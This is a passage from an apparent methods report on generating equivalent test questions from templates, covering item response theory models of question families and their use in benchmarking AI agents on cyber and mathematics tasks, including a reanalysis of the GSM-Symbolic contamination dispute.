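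The designer next works out what a solver must do and which details could change without making the question harder. Here the solver divides 2,000 by 30, gets about 67 centimetres, and compares that with 60. The exact distance and scale seem unimportant, so they become slots. The template allows a scale of 30, 60 or 90, a distance of 2,000 or 4,000, and either metric or imperial units. A program fills the slots and calculates the comparison length by dividing the distance by the scale and rounding down to a multiple of ten. If centimetres always go with kilometres and inches with miles, the template yields 12 questions, including the parent.

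Even this small template may contain a hidden radical. In five of the six combinations of scale and distance, the second length is 10% shorter than the first. In the sixth, the lengths are 133.3 and 130, a difference of 2.5%. A test-taker who estimates instead of calculating is more likely to get the sixth wrong.

Some slots also depend on each other. Gierl and Lai describe a template for medical licensing exam questions about hernias, with slots for the patient's age, sex, pain, white blood cell count and other findings. The program can't fill these slots independently, because the findings have to fit together and point to one best answer, so experts first have to specify which combinations make sense.

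Bejar and colleagues trace the method to Hively, Patterson and Page, who in 1968 described arithmetic tests using "item forms", sets of rules that define every question a test could contain. Researchers at the time knew they had to control difficulty, but psychologists could not yet explain what made one question harder than another.

### Strong and weak theory

Designers have two ways to control difficulty. One, called strong theory, uses a psychological model of the task to predict how hard each question will be. Bejar, for example, used research on mental rotation to generate spatial questions and estimate their difficulty. Designers can use this approach to deliberately produce questions of many difficulties, but it works best in narrow subjects that psychologists understand well.

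Weak theory starts with a question of known difficulty and varies only the details that experienced question writers consider harmless. Each new question should then be as hard as the original. This needs much less research, but it depends on the writers being right about what is harmless.

*Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift over time from strong to weak theory, because strong theory takes a lot of resources to develop and many subjects have no suitable model. Hacking seems to be one of these subjects. The picoCTF organisers used their own judgement to choose which details to vary, as in weak theory, but they had no difficulty measurements to start from. AutoCTF's developers hoped to learn which features predict difficulty, a first step towards strong theory.

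### Comparing siblings

Bejar and colleagues tested weak theory on 277 paid volunteers who had already taken the GRE. They used one set of templates to make three versions of a test, with questions from the same template (siblings) at the same position in each version. They randomly gave each volunteer one version. Across the first 20 positions, the difficulties of siblings correlated at 0.80 to 0.88 between versions. Siblings also had similar average response times. Bejar and colleagues concluded that the siblings were highly isomorphic, or interchangeable.

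A high correlation is weak evidence that the variants are equivalent. It shows that templates that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other, but it would be just as high if every question in one version were harder by the same amount. The groups were also small. With about 92 people per version, a significance test on one pair of siblings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is as large as 50% of people answering one question correctly and 70% answering the other correctly.

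The trial gives better evidence about whole tests. In another part of it, 243 volunteers took a 28-question adaptive test in which at least half the questions came from templates. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with their earlier GRE scores, about as well as scores do when people retake the GRE. Differences between siblings partly cancel out over a test of this length. In a simulation by the same team, unequal siblings made scores less precise but did not raise or lower them on average. The differences would cancel out less in a cyber test with only a few templates.

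Fu, Choe and colleagues (2022) compared siblings more formally in *An Evaluation of Automatic Item Generation*. They used weak theory to write 23 templates for a large-scale assessment, chose three representative questions from each, and tried them out on test-takers.

Fu and colleagues compared the questions by adapting differential item functioning, a method for finding unfair questions. The usual version checks whether people of equal ability from two groups, such as boys and girls, are equally likely to answer a question correctly. Oshima and Morris (2008) explain a form that plots each group's chance of success at every level of ability and measures the gap between the two curves. Fu and colleagues compared sibling questions instead of groups of people. This can reveal differences that don't show up in overall solve rates. For example, two questions might both have a solve rate of 60%,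 while only one of them separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

Nine of the 23 templates (39%) produced isomorphs without needing revision, five needed minor revisions, and nine needed major ones. This is a poor result for templates meant to produce interchangeable questions, and it suggests that designers should expect to revise many templates after a trial. Graf, Peterson and colleagues (2005), in *Psychometric and Cognitive Analysis as a Bias for the Design and Revision*, had already recommended repeated cycles of testing and revision for high-stakes mathematics tests.

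The true share could be higher or lower than 39%. Three questions per template give 69 pairs of siblings. If each pair were tested separately at the 5% significance level, three or four would appear different by chance even if all the siblings were equal. But three questions are a small sample of what a template can produce, and the sample could easily leave out an occasional question that is much harder than the rest.

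### When a study finds no difference

Finding no significant difference between siblings does not show that they are equally hard. Suppose 100 people answer one question and 60 get it right, while another 100 people answer its sibling and 50 get it right. The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.15), so the pair would be counted as equivalent under a simple significance test. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 24 percentage points, so the siblings could be equally hard or one could be far harder.

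Comparing success rates between studies is misleading when "no significant difference" counts as a pass. A small study will pass more templates than a large one because it has less chance of detecting real differences.

A sounder method is to set the largest acceptable difference in advance, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. This takes many more people. If two siblings both have a true solve rate of 50%, a tester needs about 1,700 people per question for an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 5 points. With a limit of 10 points, about 430 are enough, which is still far more than the roughly 32 teams per instance in picoCTF.

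### Separating the task from its setting

Sonnleitner and colleagues ran the largest of the studies that compared individual siblings, using Luxembourg's national school tests. Pupils there speak many languages at home, so most of the mathematics questions use pictures and few words. Teachers and psychologists wrote 48 templates for grades 1, 3 and 5 (ages 6, 8 and 11), half on numbers and half on shapes, and used them to generate 612 questions.

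The design separated the effect of the mathematics from that of the setting. One first-grade template asks pupils to put objects in order. Children find it natural to link larger objects with larger numbers, so the designers expected the reverse order to be harder. They expected the choice of picture to make no difference. Some of the template's 12 questions differed only in the mathematics, and others only in the picture. Reversing the order affected difficulty, as predicted.

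In total, 35,058 pupils took the main tests in 2021 and 2022. The generated questions were in separate booklets, which went to random samples of about 22,400 pupils, with 365 to 818 pupils per booklet. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between two questions in different booklets is roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, so smaller differences could easily go unnoticed.

For each template, Sonnleitner and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that gave every question its own difficulty. They then fitted a simpler model that gave questions with the same mathematical features the same difficulty. If the simpler model did not fit significantly worse, they accepted it. Otherwise they added the setting to the model, looked for features they had overlooked, and finally gave any remaining misfits their own difficulty. They counted all other questions as explained.

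| Topic and grade | Generated questions | Explained by their features |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, grade 1 | 156 | 126 (81%) |
| Numbers, grade 3 | 114 | 80 (70%) |
| Numbers, grade 5 | 90 | 82 (91%) |
| Shapes, grade 1 | 120 | 63 (53%) |
| Shapes, grade 3 | 78 | 40 (51%) |
| Shapes, grade 5 | 54 | 32 (59%) |

Sonnleitner and colleagues report averages of 82% for numbers and 65% for shapes across templates. Counted by question, the figures are 80% and 54%. The two figures differ more for shapes mainly because one first-grade template failed completely, with each of its 48 questions needing its own difficulty value. Templates that asked pupils to pick out a geometric shape were the most problematic in all three grades.

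These figures don't measure how often variants are equivalent, because a question counts as explained even if its picture made it harder, as long as other questions with the same picture were harder too. The method also groups questions when it finds no significant difference between them, and it removes misfits using the same data that revealed them. Most of the useful features were in the original design, which makes it less likely that the researchers were fitting noise, but they still call for a follow-up study with new questions.

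The setting mattered more often than the designers expected. They had chosen pictures familiar from classrooms or earlier tests and screened them for bias, but the setting still affected difficulty in six of the seven number templates tested in grade 1, seven of eight in grade 3, and two of eight in grade 5. The share of shape templates affected fell from half in grade 1 to a quarter in grade 5. Usually one picture was responsible, and Sonnleitner and colleagues found no rule that would have predicted which one.

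### Calibrating templates instead of questions

Researchers can compare siblings individually only if enough people answer each one. This is impossible when a program makes new questions during the test, because each question may reach only a few people. Researchers can instead calibrate the template by estimating one difficulty for the whole family and applying it to every new question.

A multilevel model treats generated questions as members of families and can estimate how widely the questions in a family spread around its average. Equivalence then becomes a matter of degree, so a tester doesn't have to declare each pair of questions the same or different. Researchers had tried this approach only in simulations and small demonstrations until *Automatic Item Generation Unleashed* (Attali, 2018) examined a large deployment in a low-stakes adaptive mathematics test, with many templates and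 a very large number of randomly generated questions.

Sonnleitner and colleagues cite Attali's study as one of several in which questions from the same template varied enough that the statistical model had to allow for differences between them. A template can therefore stand in for its individual questions, but a tester who ignores that variation will be too confident in the scores. How much variation is acceptable depends on what the test is for. Bejar and colleagues point out that more imprecision is acceptable in a practice test than in a high-stakes exam. A test that helps decide whether to release an AI model is closer to a high-stakes exam.

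The average difficulty of a family seems fairly stable. Chen, West and Zilles (2019), in *Predicting the difficulty of automatic item generators on exams*, studied a few hundred templates that university students saw first in practice and then in exams. On average, the success rate on a template in the exam was within 5% of the rate on students' last practice attempts. This helps in planning exams, but a template's average can stay the same even if some of its questions are much harder than others.

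### Which changes mattered to people

University students were less sensitive to small changes than young children. *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (Chen, Zilles and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 300 templates from four science and engineering courses over two years. In most cases, the values chosen for the slots had no significant effect on difficulty. Slots with fewer than ten possible values were more likely to affect it than those with a large or continuous range, because a short list sometimes contains different versions of the problem. For example, reversing a force from up to down may change the method needed, whereas changing its size from 41 to 43 newtons does not.

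The same distinction helps to explain the results from Luxembourg. Changing the numbers in a question sometimes adds a step, such as carrying in addition or borrowing in subtraction, and these added steps were among the most reliable causes of difficulty. Surprisingly, difficulty in first grade also depended on whether objects appeared in a row or a column, and whether the answer to a calculation was odd or even.

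Chen, Zilles and colleagues found that the cause of a difference was generally easy to understand once they had the data. This is encouraging for people who revise templates, but it doesn't mean they could have spotted the problem beforehand. For example, picoCTF's designers didn't foresee the trouble with a key of zero.

Whether a change matters also depends on who takes the test. Several features that made questions harder for younger children in Luxembourg, including carrying and the size of the numbers, no longer had a significant effect in grade 5, probably because the older pupils had practised them more. The setting also helped or hindered pupils with a migration background relative to others in eight of the 24 templates on each topic. Some of these results may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many combinations of features and groups. But they are a reason to doubt that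 siblings that are equally hard for people will be equally hard for a language model.

Designers could make siblings more equal by changing less between them, but this makes the template easier to recognise. In Bejar and colleagues' map template, the program always rounds the second length down, so the first length is greater in all 12 questions. A test-taker who has seen one question can answer the rest without dividing anything. Bejar and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend templates whose questions look different but have the same difficulty. Gierl and Lai describe adding variety by changing whole phrases as well as the details inside them. Each newly varied feature could be a radical, so the designer would have to test the siblings again.

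## Statistical models of difficulty for a family of questions

Testers can estimate a new question's difficulty from other questions by using item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical models that predict the chance of success from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Psychometricians developed the models for generated questions in stages, starting with one that treats every question separately.

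### The Rasch model

The Rasch model describes each test-taker by one number and each question by another. If θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the chance P of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit below. The scale has no natural zero, so analysts choose one, often by setting the average ability to zero.

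Abilities on this scale are comparable even when test-takers face different questions. The two laboratories in the earlier example each used 20 cipher challenges, of which 15 at the first and 5 at the second included the encryption program. If previous results had put the difficulty at −1 with the program and 1 without it, the first model's score of 80% would correspond to an ability of about 1.1, and the second model's 60% to about 1.0. Almost all of the 20-point gap between their scores would then be due to the mix of challenges.

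In the Rasch model, every question separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. The two-parameter model lets this vary by multiplying θ − b by a number a, the question's discrimination. With a = 2, a test-taker one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of success, compared with 73% in the Rasch model. A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success to allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. An agent is unlikely to guess a well-made flag, but leaving the flag where any agent can read it would raise the minimum chance of success in much the same way.

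### Predicting difficulty from radicals

The Rasch model can estimate a question's difficulty only after people have answered it. In 1973, the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model (LLTM), which builds difficulty out of a question's radicals instead. For question i,

b_i = η_0 + q_i1 η_1 + q_i2 η_2 + …

Here η_1 is the amount that the first radical adds to difficulty, q_i1 is the number of times question i requires it, and so on for the other radicals. η_0 is the difficulty of a question with no radicals. Experts fill in the q values before the test, and analysts estimate the η values from people's answers.

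In an invented example of a family of addition questions, a bare sum with no carries has a difficulty of −0.5, each carry adds 0.6, and putting the sum into words adds 0.9. One question says that a shop sold 268 books in May and 175 in June, and asks for the total. It needs two carries, so its difficulty is −0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.6. A pupil with an ability of 1 has a 35% chance of answering correctly. A designer who wanted this pupil to have an even chance could choose numbers that need only one carry, which lowers the difficulty to 1.0.

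Fischer tried the model on a 29-question calculus test that involved eight operations, such as differentiating a polynomial or a sine. *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) reports that the difficulties he rebuilt from the operations correlated at 0.87 with the Rasch difficulties. Six of the eight operations had a significant effect. The comparison makes sense only if the Rasch model fits the data reasonably well, since otherwise there is no meaningful difficulty to break down.

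Experts' lists of radicals can be incomplete. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a university statistics exam in which the LLTM could not explain the questions' difficulties from the statistical steps alone. The LLTM fitted as well as the Rasch model only when the analysis also included features such as a question's position in the booklet and the length of its text, both of which most designers would have called incidentals.

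The LLTM has predicted the difficulty of generated puzzles well. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between predicted and estimated difficulties for questions such as number series and figure puzzles. Designers of these puzzles control nearly everything that a solver has to do. Hacking challenges are harder to specify so completely. In AutoCTF, for example, difficulty depended partly on features that the generator did not control.

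### From an error term to a family

Under the LLTM, two questions with the same radicals have exactly the same difficulty, which the studies of siblings contradict. A simple repair is to add an error term:

b_i = η_0 + q_i1 η_1 + q_i2 η_2 + … + ε_i

The model treats ε_i as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, use R² = 1 − σ²/σ_b² to measure the share of the variance in difficulty that the radicals explain, where σ_b is the standard deviation of difficulty across all questions. If σ_b is 1 and σ is 0.4, the radicals explain 84% of the variance.

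This error term combines two different problems: the radicals may misjudge a whole family, or one sibling may differ from the rest. A hierarchical model can separate them. For question i in family f,

b_fi = μ_f + ε_fi

μ_f = η_0 + q_f1 η_1 + q_f2 η_2 + … + u_f

The family's mean difficulty is μ_f, and u_f is the part of that mean the radicals don't explain. The sibling's distance from the mean is ε_fi, and its standard deviation, σ_W, measures the spread within a family. A designer with no theory of radicals can skip the second line and estimate each μ_f directly from people's answers.

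Suppose the bookshop question's family has a mean difficulty of 1.6. A pupil with an ability of 1 has a 48% chance of solving a sibling that is 0.5 easier than the mean and a 25% chance of solving one that is 0.5 harder. The designer meant these questions to be interchangeable, but the pupil is almost twice as likely to solve the easier one.

Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration*, summarise a family by the chance of success on a randomly generated member. If σ_W is 0.5 in the addition family, this pupil's chance on a random member is about 36%, barely above the 35% on an average sibling. The spread matters much more for a pupil who gets only one question from the family, and for a contest where teams get different siblings.

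The hierarchical model is a compromise between treating sibling questions as identical and treating them as unrelated. When few people have answered a question, its estimated difficulty stays close to the family mean. As answers accumulate, the question's own results count for more. The estimate for a new question is the family mean, with σ_W as its uncertainty.

### How large the spread is in practice

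Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, fitted a family model to 1,350 children's answers on an intelligence test. The test had 33 questions, in 11 families of three. Each question showed one figure changing into another, and the child had to apply the same change to a new figure. The researchers tested whether two radicals, the number of changes and the number of shapes in the figure, could explain the families' difficulties.

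Both radicals made questions harder, but they did not explain all the differences in difficulty between families. Four of the families had the same values on both radicals, so the model gave them a single mean difficulty of −1.4. When each family was estimated separately, the four means ranged from −2.1 to −0.9, on a scale where the children's abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated spread within families was also larger in the two-radical model, at 0.53 instead of 0.35, which shows that a poor theory of radicals can make questions in the same family look less alike than they are.

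Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, compared more sibling questions, using 64 templates for pattern puzzles with six versions of each. Versions of a puzzle had the same number of shapes and rules but differed in the shapes used or in the wrong answers offered. The analysis covered 1,501 adults who each tried 16 puzzles, so about 62 people saw each version and about 375 saw each template.

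About 35% of the variation in difficulty was between versions of the same template, and Zorowitz and colleagues concluded that test designers cannot assume the versions are interchangeable. Sixty-two people are too few to measure the difficulty of one puzzle well, but the hierarchical model combines data from all 384 puzzles to estimate how much difficulty typically varies between versions. This is its main advantage over comparing versions one pair at a time.

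The model assumes that difficulty within a family follows a bell curve, but some faults do not fit that pattern. The ZOR family in picoCTF had one trivial instance and many ordinary ones, and an average spread would not describe either. A tester still needs to look for such outliers directly.

### Why more instances cannot replace more templates

Suppose a tester wants to measure hacking ability in general and treats the templates in a generator as a random sample of all the templates someone might have written. Let σ_B be the standard deviation of difficulty between templates, T the number of templates, and n the number of instances made from each. The standard formula for two-stage sampling gives the standard error of the test's average difficulty:

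SE = √(σ_B²/T + σ_W²/(T × n))

More instances shrink only the second term. With σ_B = 0.8 and σ_W = 0.4, consider two ways to make 1,000 instances:

| Templates | Instances of each | Between-template term | Within-template term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.128 | 0.00016 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.00016 | 0.11 |

Even an unlimited number of instances from the five templates would leave the standard error at 0.36. Seven templates with one instance each would give a slightly lower standard error of 0.34.

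If a model's true chance of success on a typical template is 50%, a set of five templates that is one standard error easier or harder than average moves its expected score to about 59% or 41%. With 50 templates, the score moves only to 53% or 47%. A tester who treated the 1,000 instances from the five templates as unrelated questions would report a standard error of 0.03, about a thirteenth of the true standard error.

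These spreads are invented, with 20% of the variation within templates, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If the share were 35%, as in the pattern puzzles, the standard errors would be 0.32 and 0.10.

If the tester only wants to know how well a model handles these five templates, the between-template term drops out of the formula, and more instances do reduce the error. Calibrating the difficulty of each template also removes part of the error, because the tester can allow for a template that is known to be hard. It cannot remove the part specific to one model, such as an unusual weakness at one kind of cipher. Designers also do not pick templates at random. They probably favour challenges that are easy to generate, and no formula for sampling error can correct for that choice.

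In a simulation by Geerlings and colleagues, each simulated person answered one question from every family. Increasing the number of families from 8 to 16 cut the average error in estimated ability from about 0.45 to 0.35, while increasing the number of questions in each family from 10 to 20 made almost no difference. However, each added family also made the test one question longer, which would have reduced the error anyway.

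### When testers ignore the spread

Ignoring differences between questions in the same family seems to matter little in ordinary exams. Luo and Yang simulated an adaptive test that drew on 300 questions in 30 families. When the test used difficulties predicted from the radicals instead of each question's own difficulty, it needed only a few extra questions to reach the same accuracy. The better the radicals explained difficulty, the fewer extra questions it needed. This is consistent with an earlier simulation by Bejar and colleagues.

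*Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* (Yan, 2023) simulated families with different amounts of variation and compared several ways of modelling them. Including the effects of incidentals made ability estimates more accurate, especially when the spread within families was large. All these simulations draw siblings from tidy distributions, so they provide little evidence about a generator that occasionally produces a broken or trivial instance.

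AI testers have more reason than exam boards to worry about the spread, because they can repeat a test many times. Suppose a test has 20 questions from 20 calibrated templates, all near the test-taker's level, and σ_W is 0.4. A person who answers each question once gets an ability estimate with a standard error of about 0.45, which rises only to 0.46 when differences between siblings are included. If an AI model instead attempts each question ten times, the apparent standard error falls to 0.14, but the true figure is 0.17. With 100 runs per question, the apparent error is 0.04 and the true error is 0.10. Repeating the same instances averages out the luck of individual runs, but it doesn't show whether those instances were unusually easy.

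### IRT models of AI agents

Researchers now fit these models to AI agents, treating the agent as the test-taker and the task as the question. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The tasks test defence by having agents find and repair weaknesses planted in real software. The paper fitted a Rasch model to each agent's number of successes out of four on each task.

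On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% chance of success for the four leading agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. It places 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent should solve each of them less than half the time. Refitting the model 300 times to resampled data gave a count between 48 and 78 in 95% of cases.

Every agent tried every task four times, so the Rasch model ranked the agents in the same order as their success rates. It was useful here because it put agents and tasks on one scale. It would be more useful for a generator that gave each agent different tasks.

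*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) used IRT to combine results from four coding benchmarks that had few agents in common. It treated an agent's ability as the sum of the language model's ability, θ_m, and the scaffold's contribution, θ_s. This made it possible to predict how a new pairing of model and scaffold would perform if each had appeared in other pairings. The predictions were nearly as good as those of a standard IRT model that had seen the new pairing's results.

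Adding the two parts assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. In CAIBench, matching the model and scaffold had a large effect, which suggests that the assumption may already be weak for hacking.

Ge and colleagues also predicted the difficulty of tasks from their features, much as the LLTM does. They took the features from the task description, code, tests and reference solution. They then measured how often the predictions ranked a random success above a random failure, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was 84% on new tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 72% using each agent's average success rate alone and 95% for an IRT model that had seen the results.

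Predictions for an entirely new benchmark were much worse. For SWE-bench Pro, they reached at most 70%, compared with 91% for a model that was given the results. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate. A cyber tester who wrote a template for a new kind of weakness should probably expect similarly coarse predictions, and would still need to run some agents on challenges generated from it.

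### Where the assumptions strain

Exam boards estimate difficulty from hundreds or thousands of people, but AI researchers often have only a dozen models. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 12 language models to estimate difficulties for most of the 25 benchmarks they studied, and 15 to 66 for the agent benchmarks. They chose the 12 to cover a wide range of ability and ran each up to 32 times per question. Leaving out one model at a time suggested that 12 were enough for stable estimates. This supports using the estimates for similar models, but it cannot show how hard the questions would be for a new kind of model.

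Repeated runs only partly make up for a shortage of agents. Suppose 11 agents with abilities near a task's difficulty make four attempts each. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the task's estimated difficulty is about 0.3. If each agent either always succeeds or always fails, the tester learns no more from four attempts than from one, and the standard error is about 0.6.

The CWE-bench results suggest that agents differ in how consistently they succeed on the same task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar overall success rates (64% and 67%), so a Rasch model would predict that they succeed only some of the time on similar numbers of tasks. GPT-6 Astra had 44 such tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 had 66, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. A single ability parameter cannot describe both how often an agent succeeds and how consistent it is.

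Researchers handle repeated runs in different ways. For one benchmark, Ge and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least half the attempts succeeded, which treats an agent that succeeds every time the same as one that succeeds half the time. They reached the same broad conclusions when they counted every attempt. *Messier* (2026) enters every attempt separately and drops tasks on which all attempts had the same result. Such results limit the estimate of a task's difficulty on only one side. If every agent fails, the task could be slightly too hard or impossible. Similarly, Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench is consistent with any ability above a certain level.

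AI models are also more alike than a random sample of people. Many learn from similar data, and eight of the 11 agents in CWE-bench used the same scaffold, OpenCode. If OpenCode handled one type of project badly, all eight agents might fail tasks of that type, and those tasks would look hard even if the models could solve them with other tools. CWE-bench also counts an attempt as a failure when a safety filter blocks it, so its ability estimates partly reflect willingness to do the task.

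A more basic problem is that a radical may not have the same effect on everyone. Geerlings and colleagues note that their model assumes it does, and that this assumption may fail when people use different strategies. For example, carrying makes addition harder for a child but not for an agent that can run a calculator. The weights of radicals in hacking challenges may likewise differ between people and models, or between a model with good tools and one without. Contamination can also make a task harder for one model than for another of equal ability.

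### Calibrating a cyber generator

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a family model fitted to a generator of cyber challenges. In the closest work on AI models, researchers fitted mixed models, a related method, to the generated school mathematics questions of GSM-Symbolic.

Within security, *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses AI agents to write whole software projects with planted weaknesses, which the tested agent must find and repair. Its settings control features that might act as radicals, including the amount of code, the number of weaknesses and the number of ways to exploit each one. The researchers made 353 tasks and tested nine models, each with two scaffolds. The best combination solved 28% of the tasks.

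SecProbe uses IRT to choose what to test next. After each round, it fits a two-parameter model to all the results and looks for a range of ability where there are many agents but few informative tasks. It then picks tasks suited to that range or generates new ones. This method needed up to 29.5% fewer tasks than simpler methods to produce similar ability estimates. But the model gives each task its own difficulty and discrimination, with no family mean or spread between siblings, so it can't show how much difficulty varies between tasks generated with the same settings.

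Measuring how much difficulty varies within a family of questions should be easier with AI agents than with people. Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck (2026), in *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, distinguish studies in which everyone sees every variant from those in which each person sees only some. Giving people every variant is a problem because they may learn the template as they go. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of the others, so every agent can try every variant.

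The cost looks manageable too. If 11 agents each made four attempts at every instance, a test with 20 templates and 10 instances per template would require 8,800 attempts. At CWE-bench's average of about $1.80 per attempt, that would cost around $16,000, roughly what AutoCTF estimates for a single handmade challenge. Long hacking tasks could cost much more per attempt.

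## GSM-Symbolic: a disputed test of equivalence in school mathematics

If a model does worse on new versions of a question than on the published original, it may have seen the original in training. Testers can apply this reasoning to rewritten hacking challenges, but researchers have examined it most closely in school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 published word problems into templates and found that most of the 25 language models they tested scored lower on new versions generated from them. They suggested contamination, meaning exposure to the originals in training, as one possible explanation, and also argued that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. Critics have since reanalysed the scores and rerun most of the models.

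### From 100 questions to 5,000

The originals come from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school problems published in 2021 that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The solver has to find the number of balls, which is 14. The template replaces the names and numbers with slots, with conditions that keep the answer a sensible whole number.

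Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each template and checked ten per template by hand. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. The variants form 50 sets of 100 questions, one from each template, so every set is a rewritten copy of the original test.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% on the originals and averaged 41.4% on the variants. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, fell from 80% to 74%, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Scores fell less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. This fits the idea that models had memorised the originals, because a remembered answer is still right when only the names change but wrong when the numbers do. It fits equally well with the idea that the new numbers were harder to work with.

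### Could the drop be chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking how much scores varied between sets. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 percentage points apart, although every set required the same reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied that such variation is normal for a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. If Phi-3.5-mini had an independent 82% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores across the 50 sets would typically be about 17 points apart.

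Mirzadeh and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the drop from originals to variants is larger than this variation would produce. The test treats the score on the originals as exact and compares it with the average of the 50 variant scores. For Mathstral, a gap of 1 point, or one question out of 100, would count as significant.

A fairer comparison treats the original questions as a 51st set alongside the 50 variant sets. Mathstral's scores on the variant sets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so its 6-point drop is 1.7 standard deviations. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

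Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found that three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of these four results probably come from errors in the published table of scores. In five cases, the table gives a base model and the version trained to follow instructions the same average and standard deviation on the variants. As a result, Gemma-7b appears to drop from 50% to 25.6%, the largest fall, and Llama3-8b appears to rise from 61% to 74.6%.

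Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran both models and got very different scores from the published ones. Gemma-7b scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, while Llama3-8b fell from 55% to 47.4%. Długosz and colleagues suggest that changes in model versions or small differences in prompts may explain the differences. But the biggest disagreements are in the rows with duplicated values, so a copying error seems more likely there.

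Ivanova and colleagues also looked for a general decline across models. They compared only seven models at a time because related models tend to succeed and fail together. They found some evidence of a decline, which was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level when they chose the largest model from each family.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, so a model that fails when the names change does not fully understand it. This is a reasonable argument about consistency, but it gives little support to the claim of contamination. A model that makes random mistakes will get some questions right only in the original version and others only in a changed version, so it will do no better on the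 originals overall.

### Why variants of one template are not independent

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models, all with publicly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters. This gave them each model's result on every question, which Ivanova and colleagues did not have.

These results show that variants of one template have much in common. On 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma-2-27b-it got either all 51 questions right or all 51 wrong, so the 5,000 variants can't count as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence.

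A mixed model deals with this by giving each template its own level of difficulty. For a single language model, the chance P of a right answer is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β_0 + β_1 V + u_t

where V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term u_t, called a random intercept, raises or lowers the chance for every question from template t, much like a family's mean difficulty in the models described earlier. β_1 is the effect of being a variant, after allowing for how hard the template is. Because the comparison is between questions from the same template, it can detect differences that a test of the two overall scores would miss.

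Researchers usually report this effect as an odds ratio, e^β_1. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Phi-2's odds ratio is 0.23, so if it had a 50% chance of solving a template's original question, it would have a 19% chance of solving a variant.

To measure uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted their statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They resampled whole templates because resampling single questions would have treated variants of the same template as independent again.

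Eight of the 20 models scored significantly lower on the variants, and none scored significantly higher. Because about one in 20 tests would be significant by chance alone, Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. The smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the next below 0.05/19. Only phi-2's drop remained significant. The second-smallest p-value, for Phi-3.5-mini, was 0.013, about five times its threshold.

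The other 19 models may still have had a gap. Mathstral's drop of 6.9 points was significant before correction, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's larger drop of 7.1 points was not. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. A pattern this consistent is hard to explain as noise in individual models. However, all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have scored higher on them.

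### Larger numbers in the variants

The original questions did use smaller numbers. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, the later version of the critique, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the toy template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. The original values, 62 and 14, are below these ranges, so the template can't generate the question it was based on.

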